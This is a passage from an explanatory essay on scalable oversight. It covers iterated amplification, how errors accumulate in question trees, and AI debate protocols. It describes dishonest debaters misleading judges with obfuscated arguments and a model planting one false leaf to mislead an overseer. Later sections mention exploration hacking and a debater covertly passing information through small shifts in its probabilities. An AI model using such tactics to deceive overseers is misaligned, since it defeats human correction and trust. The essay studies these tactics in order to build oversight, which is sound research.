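$X$ starts out answering at random, so $H$ can answer only questions that are easy enough to answer without help. Once $X$ has learned to answer those, $H$ can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and $X$ learns to answer the harder ones too. Each round adds roughly one layer to the tree that a single call to $X$ stands in for. If the imitation were perfect, about a hundred rounds would cover the tree of $10^{30}$ people.

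Involving a person in every example would be expensive, so Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, $H'$, to imitate how $H$ chooses subquestions and combines answers. $H'$ produces most of the training data for $X$, while $H$ keeps supplying new examples for $H'$ to learn from.

The only standard for a good answer in this cycle is the way $H$ splits questions and combines answers, so $X$ will learn any mistakes that $H$ makes consistently. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go through a similar cycle, had an external standard, because the rules of the game determined who had won.

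The cycle also discards the tree of subquestions. $X$ ends up answering in one go, and may use a completely different method from the one $H$ used. Christiano and colleagues see this flexibility as important because solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole. For an overseer it is a drawback, since there is no record of the small answers behind $X$'s answer. The overseer could ask $X$ the subquestions again, but agreement between those answers and the direct one would have the same limits as any other consistency check.

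### Whether a tree exists and whether anyone can find it

Using a tree to reach a verdict depends on the *factored cognition hypothesis*, which has two forms:

- **A checkable tree exists.** For every question, the correct answer has a tree of supporting claims. Each claim follows from the ones below it, and the judge can confidently verify every leaf. Being 80% sure of a leaf doesn't count.
- **The system finds the tree.** For every question, HCH returns the correct answer. The people in it have to think of useful subquestions themselves, without help from anyone who already knows the answer.

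The second form is stronger because a tree can be easy to check but hard to find. Suppose the question is which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,051. If someone proposes 83 and 97, the judge can check the multiplication by splitting it into $80 \times 97 = 7{,}760$ and $3 \times 97 = 291$, which add up to 8,051. But nothing in the question points to 83, and someone trying the primes in order would reach it only on the 23rd attempt. For a number with hundreds of digits, the multiplication would still split into small steps, but trying the primes in order would be hopeless.

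Debate depends mainly on the first form, because a debater who knows the answer can supply the tree. Iterated amplification depends on the second.

One reply is that HCH could use brute force, giving each of its unlimited assistants one possible divisor to check. This makes the second form more plausible for an imaginary tree of $10^{30}$ people, but it doesn't help an overseer who can make only a few hundred calls. Brute force also works only when someone can recognize the right answer on seeing it.

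*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves a result close to the first form for computation. Any problem a computer can solve can be split recursively so that each step needs only the original input and a small working memory, which grows with the logarithm of the running time. For example, the contents of a memory cell after step 1,000 depend on a few cells after step 999, so one question about the computation reduces to a few questions about the step before. The recursion may have to be exponentially deep.

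But this proof starts from a program that already solves the problem. A judge who checked every memory cell would know what the program outputs, but not whether it was the right program for the question. Ought similarly argued in 2018 that people in workspaces can carry out any algorithm, so if they fail to solve a problem, it is because they couldn't devise the algorithm through a series of short tasks.

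Ought suggested making the search for a way to split a problem part of the tree. The first subquestion would be "What approach should we take to this problem?", with its own budget and subquestions, and the second would ask for the result of following that approach. Ought expected this to be especially hard for problems that people normally solve after a long period of learning, such as an exercise halfway through a math textbook.

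### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the training cycle on five artificial tasks, with their hand-written splitting program in the place of $H$.

One task used a permutation $\sigma$ of up to 64 items. You can think of it as a room with 64 seats, where a rule tells the person in each seat which seat to move to next. The question is where the person who starts in seat $x$ will be after $k$ moves. The program halves the number of moves:

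$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

To find where a person will be after 13 moves, it asks $X$ where they will be after six moves, then where someone starting from that seat will be after six more, and looks up the last move in the rule. These lookups are the leaves of the tree, and they always returned the correct answer.

The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on correct answers. Ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used the program 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, but needed about twice as much computation per question. These splits were unusually simple, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to require many more examples.

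Accuracy fell slightly with each layer. To answer a question one layer deeper, the combined system needed several correct answers from $X$, so it was slightly less accurate than $X$ was on the previous layer. $X$ was then slightly less accurate than the combined system it was imitating.

The program for finding the shortest path through a network included a small consistency check. If $X$ proposed a first step to a point that wasn't connected to the start, the program returned a question mark instead of building on the answer. This caught impossible steps, but not possible steps in the wrong direction.

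### Summarizing books from summaries of their parts

In 2021, Wu and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family to apply decomposition to a realistic task, summarizing whole books. A simple program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, so they did not have to work out how to split the task. An average book had about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, combined the summaries 10 to 13 at a time, and then usually needed two more rounds to cover the whole book.

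The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which the model couldn't have seen in training. Two people read each book, which took over 12 hours on average. Each wrote a summary, then rated the other person's summary and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, close to human quality, and just over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

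The summaries left out some information because no single passage showed that it mattered. A clue in a mystery novel may look trivial until the end. Signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even if together they form a main theme of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Many summaries read like lists of events.

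Other mistakes came from missing context. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model wrote that he was asking for "her hand in marriage".

The people grading a higher-level summary wouldn't have caught that mistake, because they judged the summary only against its input text. If the lower-level summaries mentioned a marriage proposal, a summary that repeated it would count as accurate. People could therefore approve every step and still end up with a bad summary of the book, and the whole-book ratings were lower than those for any single step. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let graders consult the original text, but their models could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time, and the task would have become harder for the graders.

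The grading also became less reliable higher up the tree. Graders agreed less when the summaries they were given were less coherent. Training on the whole tree gave no better results than training on just the first group of passages and the summary that combined them.

Telling the model what the summary was for helped it keep the right details. In a small test, Wu and colleagues tried to answer 100 questions about books and film scripts from the final summaries alone. Ordinary summaries were enough to answer 10 of them. Including the question at every step of the tree raised the number to 29, but this meant running the whole tree again for each question.

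### What has changed since

Models can now read far more text at once and write their own splits, so the 2021 results say little about how well a current model would summarize a novel. But repeated summarizing is still a common way to handle texts that are too long, and it still loses information. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Recursive Language Models, which keep the original text available. These are the scores for GPT-5:

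| Score (%) | Repeated summarizing | Original text kept, no calls on parts | Original text kept, with calls on parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts from 1,000 documents | 70.5 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Questions about a large body of code | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Counting and comparing labels (OOLONG) | 46.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Comparing pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

Summarizing failed almost completely on the pairs, probably because the answer depended on nearly every entry and a summary has to leave some out. On the documents, most of the improvement came from keeping the original text, and calling a model on the parts added only 3.3 points. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model that summarized was smaller than the one that handled the calls. Still, it supports letting whoever combines the small answers go back to the source, as Wu and colleagues wanted to do in 2021.

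Work in the spirit of iterated amplification has also continued, still mostly on artificial problems. In 2026, Shin and colleagues trained small models to find routes through connected rooms. The models learned from their own combined answers, much as $X$ does. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* describes models trained to solve logic puzzles and evaluate positions in Go on a $4 \times 4$ board by calling themselves. Unlike the 2018 model, these models keep splitting problems after training, so an overseer would have a tree of subproblems to inspect.

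### How errors accumulate

Suppose each question splits into three subquestions and the tree has four layers below the root. That gives 81 leaf questions. If the model gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 81 answers are right is

$$0.99^{81} \approx 0.44.$$

A model that is 99% accurate on the small questions would get them all right less than half the time. The composed answer might be right somewhat more often, because some mistakes don't affect it. But someone also has to combine answers at the 40 questions above the leaves of the tree. If those steps also go wrong 1% of the time, the chance of no mistake anywhere is $0.99^{121}$, or about 30%.

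EleutherAI, an open research group, found a much steeper decline when it had GPT-3 evaluate functions defined in terms of other functions. The model did both the splitting and the combining. With one layer, it got 22.0% right by splitting and 2.8% by answering directly. With three layers, it got 0.9% right by splitting and none by answering directly. Current models make far fewer mistakes on each step than GPT-3 did, but their errors will still accumulate in a large enough tree.

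The usual remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. With three independent answers, the majority is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of at most

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

The chance that all 81 majority answers are right is then about 98%.

That improvement depends on the errors being independent, which they won't be if they come from a false belief. The table shows how much this matters when the error rate for a single answer stays at about 1%:

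| How the model answers each leaf question | Chance that all 81 are right |
|---|---|
| Once | 44% |
| Three times, with independent errors | 98% |
| Three times, with half the errors shared | 66% |
| Three times, with all errors shared | 44% |

If half the errors are shared, even a hundred answers per question wouldn't raise the chance above 67%, because voting can't remove the shared errors, which make each leaf wrong 0.5% of the time.

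### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how well voting can work when errors are mostly independent. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

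They gave each move to a separate call, which saw the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. For each move, the system kept collecting answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the correct one wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

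The chance of getting all $s$ steps of a task right is this number raised to the power $s$. With the earlier 1% error rate, a lead of two votes gives about a 99% chance of getting 81 leaves right. For a million leaves, a lead of four gives about the same chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical in very large tasks.

The system made every move correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and accepted a move once it led the alternatives by three votes.

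For voting to work, the correct answer has to be more likely than any particular wrong one. Otherwise, more votes make the system more likely to choose a wrong answer. In an early test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. On the full puzzle, some moves were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

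The puzzle was also unusually well suited to this method. All the moves were similar, the answers were short enough to compare exactly, and the strategy was in the prompt. The researchers could measure the error rate in advance because they knew the correct moves. An overseer with a hard question usually has none of these advantages.

Voting on the split itself is harder, because two good splits can look completely different. Meyerson and colleagues sketch a version in which a model proposes splits in some calls and votes on them in others. They have tried it only on multiplying large numbers and call the early results promising.

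### When errors stay bounded

In some trees, a small mistake in a leaf causes only a small mistake at the root. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, worked out how errors spread when each answer can be wrong by some amount. Suppose that a step $v$ adds an error of at most $\mathcal{E}_v$ of its own and multiplies each error in its inputs by at most $S$, its sensitivity. Then the error in its output $y$ satisfies

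$$\mathcal{E}(y) \leq \mathcal{E}_v + S \sum_i \mathcal{E}(x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are the answers it combines. An error from $h$ layers down is therefore multiplied by at most $S^h$ by the time it reaches the root.

For a tree where every question splits into $b$ subquestions, with $d$ layers below the root and an added error of at most $e$ at each step, this gives a total error at the root of at most

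$$e\left(1 + bS + (bS)^2 + \dots + (bS)^d\right).$$

So the error stays below a fixed limit at any depth if $bS$ is less than 1. Each step has to shrink the errors it receives by more than the number of branches multiplies them. For the tree with three branches and four layers, the possibilities look like this:

| How each step combines its three answers | Sensitivity $S$ | Largest error at the root |
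|---|---|---|
| Adds them | 1 | $121e$ |
| Averages them | 1/3 | $5e$ |
| Gives each half the weight it has in an average | 1/6 | less than $2e$ at any depth |

An estimate of a transit system's total cost is like the first row, although the total also grows, so the error may stay small as a percentage. Averaging several forecasts of passenger numbers is like the second row. The third could arise if the person combining the answers also relies on independent knowledge, such as what a similar system cost.

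Many judgments lack this tolerance. If a proof depends on every step, one false step can leave the conclusion unsupported, however minor the mistake looks. Chen and colleagues describe a more error-tolerant case, in which a system writes several programs and succeeds if any one of them passes the tests. An overseer can benefit similarly when several separate lines of evidence could each settle the question, as long as the judge can recognize a sound one.

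Reusing answers saves calls but can make an error more damaging. Chen and colleagues' recursive algorithm stores each answer so that it never solves the same subquestion twice. If a stored answer is wrong and five other steps use it, the error can reach the root by at least five routes, and the bound includes each of them.

They tested this algorithm with Qwen2-72B, a 2024 model, on chains of variables defined by sums and other simple operations. The model rarely chose the wrong subquestions, and most of its mistakes were in arithmetic. But the definitions listed the variables it needed to look up, so the test gives little evidence about problems where someone has to invent the subquestions.

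All these calculations assume that errors are accidental. A model trying to mislead the overseer would need only one false leaf in the right place, and could give the same false answer every time it was asked. A judge with time to check only 8 of the 81 leaves, chosen at random, would have about a 10% chance of finding the false one.

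## Letting an opponent choose which part to examine

In a tree with 81 leaves, one of them false, a judge who follows a random path down from the root will reach the false leaf once in 81 tries. Someone who knows where it is can lead the judge there in four steps. Debate gives a second AI a reason to do that. If Alice, the first AI, splits each claim into three, the procedure is:

1. Alice states an answer and three subclaims that together support it.
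2. Bob, her opponent, points to the subclaim he thinks is false.
3. Alice splits that subclaim into three more, and Bob points again.
4. After four rounds they reach a leaf, and the judge checks it. Bob wins if it is false, and Alice wins if it is true.

This works if each claim follows from its three subclaims together. A false claim then always has at least one false subclaim, so Bob can keep choosing false subclaims until he reaches a false leaf. If Alice's answer and all her subclaims are true, every path ends at a true leaf and Bob loses. The judge checks only one leaf and can skip the other 80, because Bob would have chosen a false one if he had known of any.

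Irving and colleagues proposed a looser version in 2018. Each AI gives its own answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information. For example, the judge asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each new statement could change the judge's choice, so the debate continues until one side has nothing to add. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether that is true.

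A debate can lead from a question the judge couldn't assess to one that is trivial to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI submits a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The opponent disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The opponent then says that the live system uses a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

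### What debate can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to work out how much a debate could settle. They modeled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

On its own, such a program can answer only fairly easy questions, the class P. If one AI can offer evidence, the program can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check but possibly hard to find, the class NP. Each further turn of debate seems to add harder questions. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time.

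Suppose, for example, the question is how many primes are below $2^{1000}$, a number with 302 digits. The judge can test whether one number is prime, but could never test them all. Alice states a total and separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of the counts must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it in two again, and after 1,000 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and test that one number.

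The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. In this example, Bob has to know the correct count for each half. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take him roughly $2^{500}$ steps. They describe the result as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge's time is a much smaller obstacle. In one of its protocols, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a computation with a million logic gates, the judge reads at most 23 bits. Twenty identify the gate Bob chose, and the other three are the gate's output and its two inputs. The paper proves that for any problem debate can settle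 efficiently, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. This proof also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't cover cases where Bob can't find the error.

### Debates between people

In 2019 and 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One problem is to predict what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one by any means that might work. The judges knew less physics than the debaters. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly over 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes of reading.

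Free-form debates fell well short of that, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on one. The researchers then worked in cycles, looking for a way the dishonest debater could win and changing the rules to stop it:

| What the dishonest debater did | How the rules changed |
|---|---|
| Pretended not to understand a question, or answered it with another one | Both sides list claims and objections, and the next round is about one objection only |
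| Made true claims that together suggested a false conclusion | The opponent can challenge whether the claims support the answer |
| Kept returning to the same question so that the debate never reached a leaf | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next |
| Overstated how sure it was | The score depends on the probabilities each side gives |
| Changed what a word meant from one round to the next | The opponent can cross-examine |

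Simply picking a winner rewards overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater's number looks better whenever the claim is true, so it wins 98% of the time. The researchers instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The overconfident debater then scores about 0.02 more than its opponent when the claim is true but 5.3 less when it is false. On average it scores about 0.09 less, so it does better by telling the truth.

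### Cross-examination

It was harder to stop a debater from changing the meaning of a word. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that three of them lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. She lists 2, 3 and 5 if Bob challenges the first count, and 5 and 7 if he challenges the second. Each count is right on some reading of "between", and the debate will examine only one of the counts.

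Bob could explain this trick to the judge in a sentence, but the ambiguities in the physics debates were harder to explain. In one about an iceberg with air inside it, "the iceberg" could mean the ice and the air or just the ice, and its "displacement" could mean its volume below the waterline or the weight of water it pushed aside. Sorting out every possible meaning would have taken more text than the judge had time to read.

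*Cross-examination* lets Bob question a copy of Alice saved at the moment she made her claim. The copy hasn't seen the later debate, so it doesn't know which count Bob has challenged and can't choose the more convenient meaning. Bob asks several copies whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If they say no, the second range contains only one prime, 7, and Bob challenges that count. If they say yes, then either the first range contains only 2 and 3, or Alice has counted 5 twice, and Bob challenges whichever applies. If the copies disagree, he shows their answers to the judge.

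This is the same idea as asking subquestions in separate contexts, except that an opponent picks the questions. In theory, it also extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. If Alice's copies always answer consistently, they work like a document too long for anyone to write out, and Bob can look up any line in it.

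Irving and colleagues had already found that lying is harder when the liar must commit to an answer. In a small 2018 experiment, two programs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing a total of four pixels to a judge. The honest program won 59.7% of games when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and 85.2% when the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it.

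Since nobody could copy a human debater, the OpenAI researchers let debaters replay part of the debate if an opponent's answer surprised them. They also designed a version in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions. AI systems are easy to copy, but the rule might make training unstable. A dishonest debater would gain by giving answers that its own copies could predict but its opponent couldn't, and the researchers thought this game might have no stable solution.

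### Obfuscated arguments

With these rules in place, the researchers ran into a problem they couldn't fix. It first appeared when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Arguing the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to claim that one pipe would squirt farther than the other. When arguing the honest side, she was fairly sure this was wrong and had a simpler argument based on the impossibility of perpetual motion, but she couldn't say which step in the Bernoulli argument was false.

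The researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument with so many steps that neither side can find the faulty one. They built one for every physics question they were studying, including problems about an iceberg, a ball on a string and a circular train track. Near the top of each tree, either branch could have contained the mistake, and checking every claim seemed to be the only way to find it.

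There is a general recipe for these arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim $F$, the dishonest debater picks a claim $A$ that seems about 50% likely, and argues that $A$ is true and that $A$ implies $F$. Since $F$ is false, exactly one of those two statements is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether $A$ is true.

The debater can then split $A$ by picking another uncertain claim, $B$. It argues that $B$ implies $A$, and that if $B$ implies $A$, then $A$ is true. Both statements are true if $A$ is true, and exactly one is false if $A$ is false. The debater can split every other statement in the tree the same way. If $A$ is false, ten layers of splitting produce 1,024 leaves, exactly one of which is false, and each leaf has only about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

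Factoring a large number shows the difficulty more clearly. Take 8,051 again, the product of 83 and 97. Alice could claim that it is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 29, none from 30 to 59 and none from 60 to 89. (A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 90 here.) Bob can find 83 by trial and error and point to the last range.

Now suppose Alice makes the same argument about the product of two secret primes with hundreds of digits each. Both debaters can use the Miller-Rabin test to quickly find out that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. They know that one of Alice's ranges must contain a factor, but to point to the right range each time, Bob would have to factor the number, and there is no known efficient way to do that.

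Bob tells the judge that Alice's argument has a flaw, but he can't say where. Alice replies that if there were a flaw, a capable opponent would have found it. The judge can't take Bob's word, because a dishonest Bob would say the same thing about a long argument that was correct. If vague suspicion is enough to win, Bob can defeat any long argument, but if he has to identify the flaw, Alice can win with an obfuscated one.

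Checking a few steps doesn't help much either, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is right, as is every step in the honest one. A judge who knew how hard factoring is could learn to distrust Alice's argument about ranges, but the physics arguments had no such warning sign. An expert might distrust them from experience with similar problems, but that judgment is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

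The researchers concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if there were one. This holds when the argument is short, or when it would take many separate mistakes to make its conclusion false. Amplification has the same weakness. If a person splits a question into parts that the model can't answer, the combined answer may be wrong, and its tree may look just like a good one unless someone unpacks all of it.

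### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, which avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. Alice has to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method is called doubly efficient because an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing and the judge has very little to do.

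Alice can no longer hide a flaw in questions that Bob can't answer, because he can see every step and check it easily. But she loses the main advantage of a tree, which is that nobody has to fill in most of it. An AI defending a large change to a program would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

People also don't always give the same answer to the same question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* adapts the protocol to allow for this. At each step, Alice estimates the probability of a "yes", and Bob either accepts her estimate or stops the debate. If he stops it, the judge collects many independent answers to the disputed question and compares their average with her estimate. The guarantee requires that small errors in the estimates have only a limited effect on the conclusion. With the protocol's constants, the judge would need millions of answers to one question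 even in the easiest case. Constants in proofs like this are often much larger than necessary, but the protocol is still some way from practical use.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, goes back to following a single path but no longer expects Bob to find the flaw. Each round works as follows:

1. Alice, the *prover*, splits the current claim into subclaims.
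2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives probabilities for whether they are true.
3. Alice chooses the subclaim to examine next, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

At the end, a human judges a leaf, which shows how far off Bob was. Alice gains or loses in proportion to his error, depending on whether she got its direction right. She can also earn rewards along the way if Bob's probability for a claim is inconsistent with the ones he then gives for its parts.

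Suppose Alice presents the tree of 81 leaves. One leaf is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that each leaf has a 1 in 81 chance of being false. Alice has to pick a leaf and say that his estimate is off. If she picks at random and says that the leaf is more likely to be true than Bob thinks, she gains 1/81 in 80 cases out of 81 and loses 80/81 in the other. On average she gains nothing, so stating his uncertainty is the right answer for Bob here, although it was useless in an ordinary debate.

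An honest Alice can still beat a Bob who lies. Suppose her answer is right and Bob gives it a 10% chance. When she splits it into subclaims, he can either admit that they are probably true, which contradicts his 10%, or give at least one of them a low probability. In the second case, Alice chooses that subclaim and splits it in turn. Eventually Bob either contradicts himself or makes a bad estimate for a leaf, where the human's judgment will show that he is wrong. The rewards grow with each round, so what Alice wins at that point outweighs anything she lost earlier.

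The proof has two parts. If Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and can split the question in a *stable* way, she can win against any Bob by being honest. If she is dishonest, then for any strategy she uses, some Bob with comparable computing will beat her on average, even if her argument is obfuscated or unstable.

A split is stable if small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. More exactly, suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The split is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and however the errors are related to each other,

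$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \leq \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

An argument with a smaller $\rho$ is more robust to errors in its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. At least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supportive ones, would have to be wrong to overturn that majority. In the worst case, errors could therefore always change the conclusion even if each supportive study were wrong only a quarter of the time, so $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion needs every one of its subclaims, a single error is enough to overturn it, and $\rho$ equals the number of subclaims.

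The example with 81 leaves shows why the protocol needs this assumption. If all the leaves are true and Alice is honest, a dishonest Bob can still claim that exactly one is false and assign each a 1 in 81 chance of being false. His probabilities imply that her answer is wrong, yet each is off by only 1/81. An honest Bob would give the same numbers if one leaf really were false and he couldn't find it. The protocol can't distinguish these cases, so it rejects both arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as failing safely, but it means that a debater may know the right answer and be unable to win with it. This clearly affects mathematical proofs, so they suggest that debaters support mathematical subclaims with proofs a computer can check, and use debate for the rest.

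The guarantee also holds only on average across many questions, not for each one. It requires Alice to settle on a strategy before Bob responds to it, which is harder to arrange in training than a game where honesty is best whatever the other side does. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him requires knowing the correct answers. The bound on Bob's computing includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. Such rapid growth is awkward because the most stable arguments tend to combine many pieces of evidence, like the drug studies.

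According to a July 2026 revision, three of the authors found and fixed an error in the theorem caused by how an earlier version defined stability.

### How much the repairs solve

Irving helped write both protocols but does not consider the problem of obfuscated arguments solved. "We don't have a good solution to this problem," he said in a 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He thinks it is likely, but not certain, that any method of scalable oversight could run into the problem once models are beyond what people can reliably supervise. His examples were amplification and constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles.

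*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that removes several of the limits on prover-estimator debate. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on how much each one matters to the conclusion, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

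Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published studies support a claim, and that the claim is true if a majority do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 studies don't support it. Even if Bob knows nothing about the studies and picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of picking one that doesn't support the claim. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single mistake would overturn the majority, so Bob objects.

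If the sensitivity at every layer is at most $\rho$, Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least $1/\rho^d$ in a tree with $d$ layers. The sensitivity is the same quantity as the $\rho$ in prover-estimator debate. For trees with four layers, this gives:

| How Alice supports each claim | Leaves | $\rho$ | Average number of debates to catch a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three subclaims that must all be true | 81 | 3 | at most 81 |
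| 99 studies, 66 of them supportive | about 96 million | about 4 | at most about 256 |
| 99 studies, 50 of them supportive | about 96 million | 50 | at most 6.25 million |

The method in the middle row is much better than searching the tree. About 770 debates would give Bob a 95% chance of catching a false answer among 96 million leaves. Its guarantee applies to each individual question, unlike the 2025 guarantee, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

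But in the tree of 81 leaves that must all be true, the new protocol does no better than the judge who follows a random path. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol could do substantially better if Bob and the judge can learn about the leaves only by asking for human judgments on them. Stronger methods in other fields get around this limit by examining the code that produces each judgment, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgment. So Irving's assessment still seems right for arguments that a single hidden mistake can overturn.

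Both protocols also need assumptions about the debaters. In online replies about prover-estimator debate, Irving says that Alice and Bob must be the same or similar models, so that Bob can use any shortcut Alice knows. If Alice is much stronger or very different, she may be able to build arguments that Bob can't handle. Irving also defends the requirement that Alice know the answers to her own subclaims. Without it, she could rewrite a delicate argument in a mathematical form with plenty of redundant evidence, which would make it formally stable even though nobody could answer the resulting questions.

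Even with suitable debaters, the proofs describe how they behave once training has found the best strategies, which it may never do. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau therefore asks for separate evidence that training has found them. He is particularly worried about exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying the behavior that training would reward. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) similarly argues that research on scalable oversight should center on learning.

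There is little experimental evidence on this. Irving says that most experiments since 2020, with debate or other methods, have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. He also told 80,000 Hours that when current models argue, their accuracy breaks down after a few turns. People can sustain an argument for dozens of turns, and he expects superintelligent models to do so too. A debate that ends after two or three exchanges without an obfuscated argument is therefore little evidence of what stronger debaters would do.

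A debater could also follow the rules, defend the right answer and still use the debate for its own purposes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that there are usually many honest ways to win, and a debater can choose the one that gives the judge the impression it wants about something else. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, Alice's probabilities only have to be accurate to within a margin. She can shift each one slightly to pass on information unrelated to the question, and over many rounds this can add up to a substantial amount. The paper proposes having Bob also look for small errors that persist over several rounds. This limits how much Alice can pass on but doesn't stop her completely, and it gives the judge more work.

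## Whether people judge the small questions reliably

The protocols in the previous section all end with a person judging a small question, as does an overseer's leaf-by-leaf check of a tree. The protocols' guarantees depend on that person being right, or at least right on average.

Suppose the leaf question is whether a film is about high-school activists, and the judge sees only two quotes from a review. One describes the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents", and the other describes "a movie about slumming brats". The judge will probably say yes. That answer could be wrong for three different reasons:

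- The judge misread a quote. If mistakes like this are random, a few more judges will outvote them.
- The judge tends to believe any claim that comes with some evidence. If most people share this bias, extra judges will make the same mistake, so voting won't help.
- The quotes are misleading without the rest of the review, which mentions that one of the activists is a college graduate. A judge could reason perfectly and still be wrong, because splitting the question removed the fact that settles it.

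The example comes from an experiment by Ought that ran into all three problems.

### One step of an argument at a time

In 2019, Ought began testing whether judges who see only fragments of a text can evaluate the work of experts who have read all of it. In an early version, two experts gave different answers to a question about a music review, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Other judges then decided in the same way which expert had answered each of those questions honestly.

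In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) gave judges finished trees instead:

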